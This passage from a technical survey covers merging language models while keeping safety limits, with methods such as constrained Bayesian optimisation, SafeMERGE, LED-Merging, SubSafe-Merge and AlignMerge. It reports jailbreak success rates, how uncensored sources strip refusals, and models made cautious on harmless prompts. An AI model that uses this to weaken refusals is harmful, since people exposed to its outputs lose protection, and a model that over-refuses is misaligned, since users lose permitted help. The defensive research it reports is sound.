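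Bayesian optimisation chooses each merge in light of all the earlier results. Agarwal and colleagues call their version MOBO-Merge. It begins with a few spread-out coefficient sets and then repeats a loop:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to each measure. This is a surrogate that gives both a predicted score for any untested merge and a standard deviation for the prediction, which is small near tested merges and grows further away.
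2. Use these predictions to find the coefficients expected to improve the Pareto front most.
3. Make that merge, test it and add the result to the data.

MOBO-Merge measures improvement by hypervolume, the area (or volume, with more than two measures) that the front covers above a fixed reference point. With (0, 0) as the reference point, the imaginary merges from earlier, A at (95, 40), B at (80, 50) and C at (45, 90), cover 6,400. Without B they cover 6,050. B therefore adds 350 and counts as an improvement, although no choice of weights would give it the highest weighted score.

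Agarwal and colleagues searched for merges of Qwen3-4B models and of Llama 3.1 8B models, with either two sources (instruction following and mathematics) or three (those plus code). The search used 30% of each benchmark's questions, and they checked the resulting fronts on the other 70%. They compared each 100-step run with 100 random merges, averaging over ten runs. Besides linear merging and TIES, they tried a block-wise method that splits the layers into four groups, each with its own coefficients.

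| Hypervolume on the held-out questions, MOBO-Merge / random | Linear | TIES | Block-wise linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, two sources | 0.0659 / 0.0664 | 0.0847 / 0.0739 | 0.0737 / 0.0677 |
| Qwen3-4B, three sources | 0.0131 / 0.0129 | 0.0184 / 0.0145 | 0.0161 / 0.0144 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two sources | 0.1036 / 0.1017 | 0.1145 / 0.0764 | 0.1057 / 0.0879 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three sources | 0.0430 / 0.0367 | 0.0429 / 0.0055 | 0.0634 / 0.0289 |

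The reference points differ between rows, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. MOBO-Merge did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons. It made almost no difference in the two-source linear merges, which have one coefficient to choose. In the three-source block-wise merges, which have eight, it more than doubled the Llama result but improved the Qwen result by only 12%.

The comparison slightly favours MOBO-Merge because its 4 to 18 starting merges weren't counted in the 100 steps. This could affect the smallest differences but hardly the largest. All the objectives were skills, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would find the edge of a safety basin.

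### Putting hard limits into the search

A search can enforce the limits by discarding every merge that breaks one, but if it ignores the limits when choosing which merges to test, most of the merges it tests may be unusable. MOBO-Merge, for example, would count merge C as an improvement to the Pareto front even if C refused too few jailbreaks to be released.

Evolutionary algorithms can build the limits into selection. A merge that meets every limit ranks above one that doesn't, and of two merges that break limits, the one with the smaller total violation ranks higher. The search can therefore move towards the feasible region before it has found any feasible merge.

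In Bayesian optimisation, the developer fits a separate surrogate to each measure that has a limit. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes the general problem, in which the goal and the limits have no known formula and the algorithm must estimate both from noisy tests. One of its examples is a limit on the fraction of users who get a good enough signal. For merging, the surrogates should predict the measured rates rather than only pass or fail, because a jailbreak refusal rate of 79% is much more informative than a "fail" about where merges start to violate the limit.

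A common rule for choosing the next test multiplies the expected improvement in helpfulness by the probability that all limits hold. If f* is the helpfulness of the best feasible merge so far, and the surrogate predicts a helpfulness of μ with standard deviation σ, the expected improvement is

EI = (μ − f*)·Φ(z) + σ·φ(z), with z = (μ − f*)/σ

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. For a limit L on a measure with prediction μₛ and standard deviation σₛ, the probability of meeting the limit is Φ((μₛ − L)/σₛ). If the errors are independent, the probability of meeting every limit is the product of these probabilities.

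The next table shows one step with made-up numbers. The merge must refuse at least 80% of jailbreaks and answer at least 80% of harmless prompts, and the best feasible merge so far scores 60 on helpfulness.

| Illustrative predictions | Candidate D | Candidate E | Candidate F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 61 ± 2 | 68 ± 4 | 64 ± 4 |
| Jailbreaks refused | 86 ± 3 | 74 ± 4 | 82 ± 4 |
| Harmless prompts answered | 88 ± 4 | 90 ± 4 | 84 ± 4 |
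| Expected improvement | 1.4 | 8.0 | 4.3 |
| Probability that both limits hold | 95.5% | 6.6% | 58.2% |
| Product | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

For candidate F, z is (64 − 60)/4 = 1, so the expected improvement is 4 × 0.841 + 4 × 0.242 = 4.3. Its predicted jailbreak score is half a standard deviation above the limit, so it has a 69% chance of meeting that limit. Its predicted score on harmless prompts is one standard deviation above the limit, which gives an 84% chance. Multiplying the two gives a 58% chance of meeting both. The rule selects F over candidate E, which has the largest predicted gain but will almost certainly fail on jailbreaks, and candidate D, which is nearly sure to pass but has little predicted gain.

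Suppose F turns out to refuse 78% of jailbreaks. The developer rules it out for release but keeps the result, which lowers the predictions for similar merges in the next step. If no merge has met every limit yet, there is no f* to improve on, and the developer can search for the merge most likely to pass.

The independence assumption is doubtful, because a merge that refuses more jailbreaks often answers fewer harmless prompts. The assumption hardly matters with two limits, since F would have a 53% chance of meeting both even if the errors were as negatively correlated as possible. It matters more as limits are added. A merge with a 90% chance of meeting each of ten limits has a 35% chance of meeting them all if the errors are independent, but up to a 90% chance if the measures rise and fall together.

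A safety margin is stricter. *Quantum Safe-Set Bayesian Optimization for Quality Improvement in Fuselage Assembly* (2025) applies one to the forces that machines exert on aircraft parts, accepting a setting only if even a pessimistic prediction satisfies the limit. If the merge search required every prediction to clear its limit by one standard deviation, F would fail on jailbreaks because 82 − 4 = 78 is below the limit, and only D would remain.

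Aircraft assembly needs that caution because testing a bad setting can break the part. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* likewise starts from a set of settings known to be safe and tests only those predicted to be feasible, so it can miss a better region that it cannot reach from there. But testing an unsafe merge on an isolated computer harms nobody, so a developer can explore freely, even testing merges near a suspected sharp drop in a constrained score to locate it, and apply the margin only when choosing which merge to keep.

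The search also needs a margin because it tries many merges, and some may pass by luck. If a merge truly refuses 78% of jailbreaks, a test with 400 prompts has a standard error of about two points, so the merge has roughly a one in six chance of reaching the required 80%. Among ten such merges with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is over 80%. Setting the limit a few points higher during the search reduces this risk, but the selected merge still needs a final test on new prompts.

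In MAP, Li and colleagues merged eight image-recognition models and maximised accuracy on one task while requiring at least 40% on each of the others. With the same budget of 250 merges, MAP found a more varied set of solutions than direct search. When they raised the minimum to 65% of each single-task model's accuracy, direct search found no feasible merge. An empty result can therefore come from a weak search as well as from limits that no merge can meet. Their limits were on task accuracy, and a refusal rate that drops suddenly would be harder to fit with the quadratics MAP uses.

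### Choosing a search method

The number of coefficients matters most. A grid with steps of 0.1 has 11 points for one coefficient, 121 for two and over 200 million for eight. With the same steps, a grid for three sources whose coefficients add up to 1 has only 66 points, which is fewer merges than MOBO-Merge tested for the same problem.

| Search method | Free coefficients | Merges tested | Main weakness with hard limits |
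|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grid | 1 or 2 | 11 to 121, in steps of 0.1 | Can miss an edge between points |
| By hand, as for Command A | 5 in each merge | Depends on the team | Side effects are hard to predict |
| Evolutionary | Several | 1,000 in the search that MERGE³ speeds up | Needs the most tests |
| Quadratic surrogates (MAP) | 2 to 8 | 30 to 250 | Smooths over sudden drops |
| Bayesian optimisation (MOBO-Merge) | 1 to 8 | 104 to 118 | Smooth surrogates can also misjudge a drop |

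When each evaluation takes a lot of compute, a surrogate soon saves more than it uses. With hard limits, unlike with a weighted score, the developer can also stop testing a merge as soon as it has clearly failed one. For example, if a merge must refuse at least 80% of jailbreaks and refuses only 50 of the first 100, the developer can skip its mathematics and coding tests. If most candidates fail, running the decisive safety tests first could reduce the compute needed for a search several-fold.

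Noise is another reason to prefer surrogates, because they combine results from neighbouring merges, while a grid search uses only each merge's own result. But if a test has only 40 prompts in an important category, a better search algorithm won't make up for the missing data, and the developer would do better to test fewer merges with more prompts each.

For two source models and one coefficient, a plain grid search is enough. It also shows how the scores change across the whole range, including any sudden drop. If the merge passes at 0.6 and fails at 0.7, the developer can test the midpoint and keep halving the gap. Three such tests will locate the edge between passing and failing to within about 0.01, as long as the gap contains only one edge and noise doesn't obscure it. A merge some way back from the edge, such as 0.5, is then the better one to keep, even if it is slightly less helpful.

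## Protecting safety inside the merge

A merge coefficient scales everything in a task vector. If a mathematics source model has lost some of its refusals, lowering its coefficient weakens both the skill and the damage, and there may be no value that keeps enough of the skill while removing enough of the damage. Several methods try to separate the two inside the weights. Some act on whole vectors or layers, others on single weights or directions, and one adds a penalty based on how the model internally represents safe and unsafe prompts.

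### Whole vectors and selected layers

The coarsest approach treats safety training as a separate source for the merge. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar et al., 2025) introduces MergeAlign, which interpolates between a domain vector and an alignment vector. The domain vector is an expert's change in weights from the pretrained model, and the alignment vector is a safety-trained model's change from that same pretrained model. The linear form is the merge that Zamir and colleagues used for their language experts, with one coefficient for each vector.

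The method needs the weights of three models and no new safety examples. Thakkar and colleagues applied it to Llama 3 experts in medicine and finance. The alignment vector can supply only as much safety as the model it came from has. Both coefficients also act on every weight, so a much longer domain vector could overwhelm the alignment vector, as the refusal vector overwhelmed harm grading in the Gemma merges.

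RESTA, an earlier method by Bhardwaj and colleagues (2024), instead takes the task vector of a model trained to give harmful answers and subtracts a fraction of it from the expert. Ilharco and colleagues used a similar subtraction to make GPT-2 less toxic.

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, argue that changing the whole model sacrifices too much skill, so they change only selected layers. They fine-tuned each of four chat models on harmless data, such as the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on for each chosen weight matrix. They also trained a second, "safe" copy of each chat model on up to 2,500 public examples of harmful requests with safe answers. This copy has no task-specific training, so a developer can reuse it for other experts.

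SafeMERGE then handles each adapted matrix, which the paper calls a layer, in three steps:

1. Subtract the pretrained model's weights from the chat model's weights. The result, V, estimates what safety training changed in that layer.
2. Compute C = V·Vᵀ/‖V‖, apply it to the expert's change Δ_f, and take the similarity ρ = cos(Δ_f, C·Δ_f).
3. If ρ is at or above a threshold t, leave the layer alone. If it is below t, replace the expert's change with α·Δ_f + (1−α)·Δ_s, where Δ_s is the safe copy's change.

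With t = 0.7 and α = 0.8, for example, a layer with a similarity of 0.75 stays as it is, while one with a similarity of 0.6 becomes a mixture of 80% expert and 20% safe copy. Raising t mixes more layers, and lowering α puts more of the safe copy into each mixture. The best thresholds were between 0.65 and 0.75, and the best mixing weights were mostly between 0.6 and 0.9. At those settings, SafeMERGE mixed 28 or 29 of the 64 adapted matrices in the Llama models and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models.

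The next table gives the share of GSM8K problems solved, followed by the share of harmful answers on DirectHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests.

| GSM8K solved / harmful answers (%) | Chat model | Fine-tuned | RESTA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.7 / 5.0 | 27.4 / 27.8 | 24.9 / 7.5 | 27.0 / 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 / 11.3 | 78.2 / 28.3 | 74.2 / 11.9 | 78.5 / 8.8 |
| Qwen2 7B | 58.4 / 18.2 | 70.1 / 25.3 | 60.7 / 18.8 | 72.9 / 8.2 |
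| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.6 / 14.2 | 77.0 / 22.1 | 56.3 / 18.3 | 78.4 / 10.1 |

RESTA lost most of the improvement in arithmetic that fine-tuning had produced, while SafeMERGE kept nearly all of it. Djuhera and colleagues had to rebuild RESTA's harmful vector from other data, so these results may understate how well RESTA works.

If the merged model must not give more harmful answers than the chat model it came from, SafeMERGE meets that limit for Llama 3.1 and both Qwen models. It does so on all five training sets in the paper, which also cover medical and telecommunications questions, and on a second set of harmful prompts, HexPhi. It exceeds the limit every time for Llama 2, which was the safest model to begin with and so had the hardest limit to meet.

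Djuhera and colleagues chose their settings on the same tests they report, because those tests have no separate tuning set. For Llama 3.1, they also tuned on a fifth of the data and tested on the rest, and found about the same threshold and similar scores. The choice of similarity measure mattered much more. When they picked layers by the size of the change instead of its angle, Llama 3.1's GSM8K score fell to 42.1%, and it still gave harmful answers 17.4% of the time. Merging the layers with TIES instead of a plain average returned three of the four models' arithmetic scores to roughly the chat model's level.

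The paper describes the threshold as catching changes that oppose the safety direction, but the similarity formula can't distinguish opposition from agreement. If Δ_f changes sign, C·Δ_f changes sign too, and the cosine stays the same. A layer whose fine-tuning exactly undid its safety training would therefore get the same score as a layer whose fine-tuning repeated it. That may do little harm with experts trained on arithmetic or medicine, since their training doesn't aim to reverse the safety training. It could do a lot of harm with an uncensored source, but Djuhera and colleagues tested neither uncensored sources nor jailbreaks.

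### Single weights: LED-Merging

A layer holds millions of weights, and only some of them may matter for refusals. *LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scores and selects individual weights, though the paper calls them neurons.

The first step is to locate. For each task, including safety, the method runs example questions and answers through the model and scores each weight θ by

importance = average of |θ · ∂L/∂θ|

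where L is the loss on the example. The score roughly estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01.

The second step, elect, scores the weights in both the base model and the fine-tuned model and keeps only those that rank near the top in both. The third step, disjoin, removes both tasks' changes to any weight elected for both. The merge then adds up what is left of the task vectors.

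The toy vectors from earlier, A = (8, 1, −6, 2) for coding and B = (2, −4, 4, 1) for safety, make the last step concrete. Say the method elects weights 1 and 3 for A and weights 2 and 3 for B. Both want weight 3, so both lose it. A becomes (8, 0, 0, 0), B becomes (0, −4, 0, 0), and with coefficients of 1 the merge is (8, −4, 0, 0). TIES gave the third weight to A. LED-Merging returns it to the base model's value, and in Ma and colleagues' experiments the base was a pretrained model with no safety training, so the safety source's change there disappears as well. (Their printed formula for this step would remove nothing when there are only two sources. That must be a slip, because the step had a large effect in a two-source merge.)

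The tests covered Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 13B models. The Llama 3 merges in the next table also include a code source.

| % | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: GSM8K | Llama 3: attack success | Llama 3: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat source | 54.8 | 50.2 | 21.5 | 81.1 |
| Mathematics source | 46.0 | 75.4 | 42.0 | 79.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 55.8 | 60.9 | 32.0 | 13.1 |
| TIES | 62.0 | 59.2 | 41.3 | 53.0 |
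| LED-Merging | 16.0 | 50.3 | 20.8 | 52.4 |
| LED-Merging without disjoining | 63.0 | 72.9 | – | – |

LED-Merging had the lowest attack success rate in both model families, but the merged models lost mathematical ability. The abstract reports that the method preserves 95% of utility, yet on Llama 3 the merged model solved 52.4% of GSM8K, about two thirds of the mathematics source's 79.0%. The chat source alone solved 81.1%, so anyone who wanted mathematics would have done better not to merge. The merge did improve code, passing 44.6% of the MBPP problems against the chat source's 1%. On Mistral, the merged model solved no more of GSM8K than the chat source.

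The last row of the table shows that the disjoin step caused the loss in mathematics. Without the step, the Mistral merge kept 72.9% on GSM8K but complied with 63% of harmful requests. With it, both numbers fell sharply. A developer with a strict limit on attack success might still accept this harsh tradeoff.

It is also unclear why the Mistral merge is so safe. Its two source models complied with 55% and 46% of harmful requests, but the merge complied with 16%. Keeping only the top tenth of the safety source's weights lowered the rate further, to 7.75%, which is odd if those weights make the merge refuse. Ma and colleagues warn that a merge can look safe because it no longer follows instructions, and they print examples from other methods where the model returns its own prompt template instead of an answer. Their own merge still solves half of GSM8K, so it hasn't broken down to that extent.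 But they did not test it on harmless requests that sound alarming, so we can't tell how much of the drop to 16% comes from good judgement and how much from blanket caution.

### Directions: SubSafe-Merge

Ma and colleagues found that the 20% of weights most important for safety overlap heavily with the 20% most important for mathematics or code, especially in the attention layers. A method that must give up every shared weight therefore gives up many of them. But two changes can use the same weights without interfering. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) both change both weights, but they are at right angles, so removing one leaves the other intact.

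SubSafe-Merge, from *When Skills Meet Safety*, subtracts the weights of a public copy of the chat model that no longer refuses from those of the original. The strongest few directions of that difference in each layer form the safety subspace. Before merging, the method removes the part of each task vector that lies in this subspace. It needs no safety data or training, but it does need an already published non-refusing copy of the same chat model.

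In two dimensions, let the safety subspace be the single direction u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and let a source's task vector be (5, 0). The calculation is

- amount along u: 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3
- part to remove: 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4)
- part to keep: (5, 0) − (1.8, 2.4) = (3.2, −2.4)

The remaining part is perpendicular to u, since 3.2 × 0.6 − 2.4 × 0.8 = 0. The overlap is the share of the vector's squared length that lies in the subspace, here 9/25 = 0.36. A skill vector of (4, −3) has an overlap of 0, so the projection leaves it unchanged. A vector of (−3, −4), which points opposite to u, has an overlap of 1, so the projection removes it entirely. The projection also removes (3, 4), which points along u and might have strengthened refusals, so a developer shouldn't apply it to the safety source.

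The paper tests whether the subspace carries refusals by removing its strongest direction from Qwen2.5-7B's own weights. This raised the attack success rate with fixed prompts from 20% to 64%, but lowered the GSM8K and MMLU scores by only about a point each.

The main experiment merges an uncensored source into each of three chat models with a coefficient of 0.6, with and without the projection.

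| Attack success, fixed prompts | Chat model | Plain merge | SubSafe-Merge | GSM8K, plain / SubSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.5% | 46.0% | 18.2% | 80% / 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0% | 30.7% | 18.0% | 69% / 71% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.3% | 59.0% | 48.0% | 49% / 49% |

The projection restored all three merges to about the chat model's level of safety. On Qwen, it also worked better than lowering the coefficient, since the plain merge still complied with 27% of harmful requests at a coefficient of 0.2. The projection could not make a merge safer than the underlying model, and adaptive attacks succeeded against the Mistral merge about as often with the projection as without it.

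However, the experiment is a mild test. The uncensored source had an overlap of 0.99, because its makers had removed its refusals in the same way as in the copy that defines the subspace. Projecting out the subspace leaves less than 1% of the squared length of the source's task vector, so the repaired merge is nearly the original chat model. Mathematics scores would be expected to stay the same, since the source had added no mathematical skill. Five ordinary fine-tunings of Qwen, for mathematics, code, medicine, finance and law, give better evidence that real skills would survive the projection. All had overlaps of about 0.001, so the projection would barely change them.

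Developers can use the same number to screen source models before merging, and reject or project any with high overlap. The calculation needs only the weights. *When Skills Meet Safety* tried this screen on six public versions of Qwen2.5-7B that their makers describe as uncensored or stripped of refusals, and on a version fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset.

| Source for Qwen2.5 7B | Overlap | Attack success, alone | Plain merge | SubSafe-Merge |
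|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored, same method as the reference copy | 0.99 | 61% | 46% | 18% |
| Uncensored, second model | 0.32 | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| Uncensored, third model | 0.29 | 67% | – | – |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 0.034 | – | 28% | 29% |
| Labelled uncensored, but hardly changed | 0.003 | 21% | – | – |
| Uncensored, fourth model | 0.002 | 42% | – | – |
| Uncensored by further training | 0.001 | 63% | 47% | 45% |

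The last row is a false negative. The model complies with 63% of harmful requests, but its overlap is as low as a mathematics expert's, so no cut-off on the overlap could separate it from a harmless source. Merging it raised Qwen's attack success rate from 20% to 47%, and the projection lowered that by only two points. The Alpaca row shows milder damage of the same kind. Ordinary instruction data weakened refusals through changes outside the subspace, and the projection did not help.

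The projection's effect therefore depends on how much of the damage lies in the subspace. It repaired all of the damage at an overlap of 0.99, some at 0.32 and almost none at 0.001. A high overlap is a good reason to reject a source, but a low overlap is little evidence that the source is safe. Running the source on a few hundred harmful prompts would have exposed the false negative, and the paper acknowledges that direct testing is the more sensitive check.

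The paper also compares its method with a baseline it calls SafeMERGE and finds the two about equal. This baseline deletes a layer's change when much of it lies inside the safety subspace. The published SafeMERGE does nearly the reverse. It leaves a layer alone when the layer's change is closely aligned with the safety subspace and mixes in a safe copy when it is not, so the comparison does not show how well the published method performs.

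### A budget on alignment: AlignMerge

The methods so far edit the weights by a rule and leave it to later tests to show whether the result is safe enough. AlignMerge begins with a constraint. Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, state the problem as

minimise λ₁·L₁(θ) + … + λₙ·Lₙ(θ) subject to A(θ) ≥ A_min

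Each L is the loss on one expert's task, A measures alignment, and A_min is a fraction ρ of the instruction-tuned starting model's alignment score. If that model scores 0.90 and ρ is 0.95, the merged model must score at least 0.855.

For A they use the Alignment Quality Index (AQI), which measures how cleanly a model's internal activations separate safe from unsafe examples, so it doesn't depend on the wording of any one answer. It is based on the ratio of the squared distance between the two group means to the sum of the variances within the groups. Suppose the safe examples sit at 1 and 3 on a single scale and the unsafe ones at 7 and 9. The means are 6 apart, each group has a variance of 1, and the ratio is 36/(1 + 1) = 18. If a merge moves the unsafe examples to 4 and 6, the ratio drops to 9/2 = 4.5. The full index combines two such measures over many layers. Roy and colleagues give more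 than one formula for the combination, so a developer who sets a limit on AQI must first choose an exact definition.

They do not solve the constrained problem directly. Instead, they look for the change δ from the instruction-tuned model that minimises a sum of three terms:

L_geo + λ_align·L_align + λ_bud·L_bud

The first term keeps the merge close to the experts. It measures distance with the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how strongly the model's predictions react to small parameter changes in each direction. The same matrix multiplies every expert's distance, so it cancels when this term is minimised alone. The minimum is then the familiar weighted average of the task vectors, with larger weights for experts with higher alignment scores.

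The second term penalises movement in the directions that most affect the model's behaviour on safety examples. Suppose the average of the task vectors is (5, 5), and only the first direction matters for safety, with a sensitivity of 4. With ordinary distances in the first term and λ_align = 1, the merge minimises (δ₁ − 5)² + 4δ₁² in that direction. This gives δ₁ = 5/(1 + 4) = 1, so the merge becomes (1, 5). As λ_align grows, the first entry approaches 0, the value a projection would give.

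The third term is the budget:

L_bud = [max(0, A_min − A(θ))]²

This is a soft penalty, although the paper's conclusion calls alignment a hard invariant. In Roy and colleagues' example, a merge that scores 0.84 against a limit of 0.855 incurs a penalty of only 0.000225. Because the shortfall is squared, small violations add very little to the total. Suppose that near the limit, each unit of alignment given up lowers the other two terms by g. A shortfall of v then changes the total by −g·v + λ_bud·v², which is smallest at v = g/(2·λ_bud). With g = 0.02 and λ_bud = 1, the best merge falls 0.01 short. A larger λ_bud reduces the shortfall but never removes it, so even a perfect optimiser will break the limit slightly whenever meeting it would raise the other two terms.

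Roy and colleagues merged instruction-tuned and safety-tuned models with task experts in five model families. The results below are for Llama 3 8B. Drift is the distance moved in the safety-sensitive directions.

| | AQI | Toxic answers | Reasoning | Drift | Budget violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.62 | 18.4% | 73.5 | 0 | 0% |
| Safety-tuned model | 0.78 | 6.1% | 69.2 | 0.18 | 0% |
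| Plain averaging | 0.59 | 22.7% | 78.4 | 0.31 | 27.6% |
| AlignMerge | 0.77 | 8.3% | 79.6 | 0.16 | 3.2% |
| AlignMerge without L_align | 0.70 | 14.7% | 79.1 | 0.24 | 14.9% |
| AlignMerge without L_bud | 0.71 | 13.9% | 79.0 | 0.22 | 16.8% |

AlignMerge kept almost all of the safety-tuned model's AQI and reasoned about as well as the experts. It broke the budget 3.2% of the time here and 4.7% on average over the other four families. Those percentages may count optimisation steps or groups of prompts. They presumably don't count finished models that fell short, because the budget can't exceed the instruction-tuned model's 0.62 and even the two reduced versions scored well above that.

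The two safety terms had similar effects in the ablations. Dropping the direction penalty raised violations almost as much as dropping the budget did, and dropping either one increased drift. Neither change improved reasoning, so in these results the safety terms reduced skill very little.

The comparison with other methods is weaker. Roy and colleagues include a row for MergeAlign, with an AQI of 0.73 and 10.5% toxic answers, but they credit the method to Hammoud and colleagues and describe it as tuning coefficients on synthetic safety data. That is the remedy from *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, so the row may not measure Thakkar and colleagues' MergeAlign. Roy and colleagues also misdescribe SafeMERGE as an all-or-nothing choice between the expert's layer and the safe one, with no mixing weight.

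AlignMerge also needs the most preparation of these methods. A developer must compute gradients on task data and on a curated set of safety examples. The paper gives about 2,000 gradient samples, reduced to 64 directions, as a typical setting. It also offers a lighter version in which the developer merges by any standard method, measures drift and AQI, and rejects any merge that fails a preset limit. This turns the soft budget into a hard constraint, but the constraint is still on AQI.

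### From a limit on weights to a limit on behaviour

| Method | What it restricts | What it needs | Models tested | Main result | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MergeAlign | Nothing; adds a whole alignment vector | Pretrained, expert and aligned weights | Llama 3 experts in medicine and finance | Better trade-off between knowledge and safety | Only as safe as the aligned model |
| SafeMERGE | Layers below a similarity threshold | Pretrained and chat weights; a safe copy trained on up to 2,500 examples | Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Qwen2.5 | Harmful answers on Llama 3.1 from 28.3% to 8.8% | The score ignores the sign of a change |
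| LED-Merging | Weights that more than one task elects | Example questions and answers for every task | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 13B | Attack success on Mistral 16%, against 56% for task arithmetic | Heavy loss of mathematics |
| SubSafe-Merge | Directions in a safety subspace | A non-refusing copy of the chat model | Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral | Attack success on Qwen from 46% to 18% | Misses damage outside the subspace |
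| AlignMerge | Movement in sensitive directions; AQI | Gradients on task and safety examples | Five families, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2 | Toxic answers on Llama 3 8.3%, against 22.7% for averaging | The penalty allows violations |

The main results come from different tests and different sources, so the table can't rank the methods.

A developer can enforce some of these restrictions exactly. After SubSafe-Merge, every task vector has zero overlap with the safety subspace, and a computer can confirm this in minutes. But two Qwen merges that both met this condition complied with 18% and 45% of harmful requests. The rates differed because the changes that weakened safety were inside the subspace for one source model and outside it for the other.

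AlignMerge's drift measure has a similar weakness. The safety-tuned Llama 3 model had moved further in the sensitive directions than the AlignMerge model, 0.18 against 0.16, yet it gave fewer toxic answers. Drift measures how far a model has moved, but not whether it became safer or more dangerous. AQI follows behaviour more closely in that table, but AlignMerge still came within 0.01 of the safety-tuned model's AQI while giving about a third more toxic answers.

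Roy and colleagues still have a serious argument for looking inside the model. Refusal rates depend on the test prompts and on the settings used to generate answers. A merge could keep its refusal rate on a fixed test while its internal representations of safe and unsafe requests become less distinct, which new prompts might then exploit. AQI might give an early warning of that. But it is an average over a finite set of examples, and Roy and colleagues accept that rare but catastrophic failures may hardly change it. A limit on AQI can usefully supplement a limit on attack success but can't replace it.

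Calibration could make the internal measures more useful. A developer could test a few dozen merges, find the overlap or AQI threshold beyond which none met the behavioural limits, and skip later candidates beyond it. This would save testing, much as the surrogates do in a coefficient search. But the threshold works only for sources like those used to calibrate it; for example, the last uncensored Qwen model would have passed an overlap threshold calibrated on the first.

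In a constrained search, the developer chooses the settings of these methods along with the merge coefficients. SafeMERGE, for example, adds a threshold and a mixing weight. The developer accepts a combination only if the merged model passes its tests. These methods are useful under hard limits mainly because they produce merges that no choice of plain coefficients could, and some of those merges may meet the limits when a linear merge does not.

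Those tests have to include over-refusal, which the research on these methods has mostly neglected. The papers on SafeMERGE, LED-Merging and SubSafe-Merge did not measure it. Roy and colleagues put refusal rates in an appendix, and their main comparison has no score for over-refusal. The risk of over-refusal is probably lowest for SubSafe-Merge, which only removes part of a source's change. It is higher for SafeMERGE, whose safe copy was trained on harmful requests paired with safe answers. Mixing in that copy's layers could make the merged model cautious about harmless prompts, as the refusing source did in the Gemma merges.

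## Keeping the merged model factual

A merged model that meets every limit on refusals and jailbreaks may still state more falsehoods than its source models. A single limit on factuality isn't enough to prevent this, because factuality involves separate behaviours: giving correct answers, indicating when it lacks an answer, and staying faithful to text or images the user supplies. Merging can improve one of these while damaging another.

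### Equal accuracy, different guessing

Suppose two source models and their merge each answer the same 100 factual questions.

| Out of 100 questions | Guessing source | Cautious source | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Wrong | 45 | 10 | 12 |
| Declined | 5 | 40 | 18 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 45% | 10% | 12% |
| Wrong, as a share of those attempted | 47% | 17% | 15% |
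| Wrong, as a share of those not answered correctly | 90% | 20% | 40% |

The two sources have the same accuracy, but the guessing source produces more than four times as many falsehoods. The merged model is more accurate than either. Whether it hallucinates more than the cautious source depends on the denominator used. Its hallucination rate is slightly higher on the first measure, slightly lower on the second and twice as high on the third, so it would meet a limit of "no worse than the cautious source" only on the second.

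Leading models do differ this much. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses the third denominator, so its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), the firm reported rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A model with a high rate can still give fewer wrong answers than one with a low rate. A model with a 59% rate that answers 90% of questions correctly is wrong on about 6% of all questions, while one with an 11% rate that answers 20% correctly is wrong on about 9%.

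TruthfulQA, the test merging papers use most readily, covers only part of the problem. *TruthfulQA* (2021) has 817 questions in 38 categories, and the best model of the time was truthful on 58% of them, against 94% for people. *HalluLens* (2025) argues that TruthfulQA tests factuality rather than hallucination, because many of the errors it catches are human misconceptions that the model learned from training data. The answers to some questions also change over time, and some official answers are so odd that reasonable replies count as wrong. A merged model could therefore score higher on TruthfulQA and still invent just as many details about obscure people.

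### Merging models or mixing their training data

A developer can train one model on the specialist models' combined training data instead of merging the models. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

They started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The pairs came from ten public datasets in five groups:

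- helpfulness: HelpSteer, Py-DPO, Distilabel-Orca and Distilabel-Capybara
- honesty: Truthy-DPO and GRATH
- harmlessness: UltraSafety
- helpfulness and honesty: UltraFeedback
- helpfulness and harmlessness: PKU-SafeRLHF and Nectar

For merging, they trained one model on each of the five groups and combined the models with twelve existing methods. Plain averaging, Rewarded Soup and task arithmetic are linear. TIES, DARE, DELLA and Breadcrumbs discard some entries of the task vectors, and the last three also have versions that add TIES's sign election. Model Stock estimates the centre of the region where good weights lie. TSVM works on singular values, as does RESM, the paper's own method.

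The three data-mixing methods choose what goes into a single training run. The heuristic method sets the ratio of honesty and harmlessness data to helpfulness data, and a ratio of one to ten usually worked best. The second method selects data with ArmoRM, a model that scores answers on several qualities. Hummer uses GPT-4 to help estimate how much the datasets conflict, and keeps the conflict below 20%.

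The next table shows a selection of the results. Higher is better in every column.

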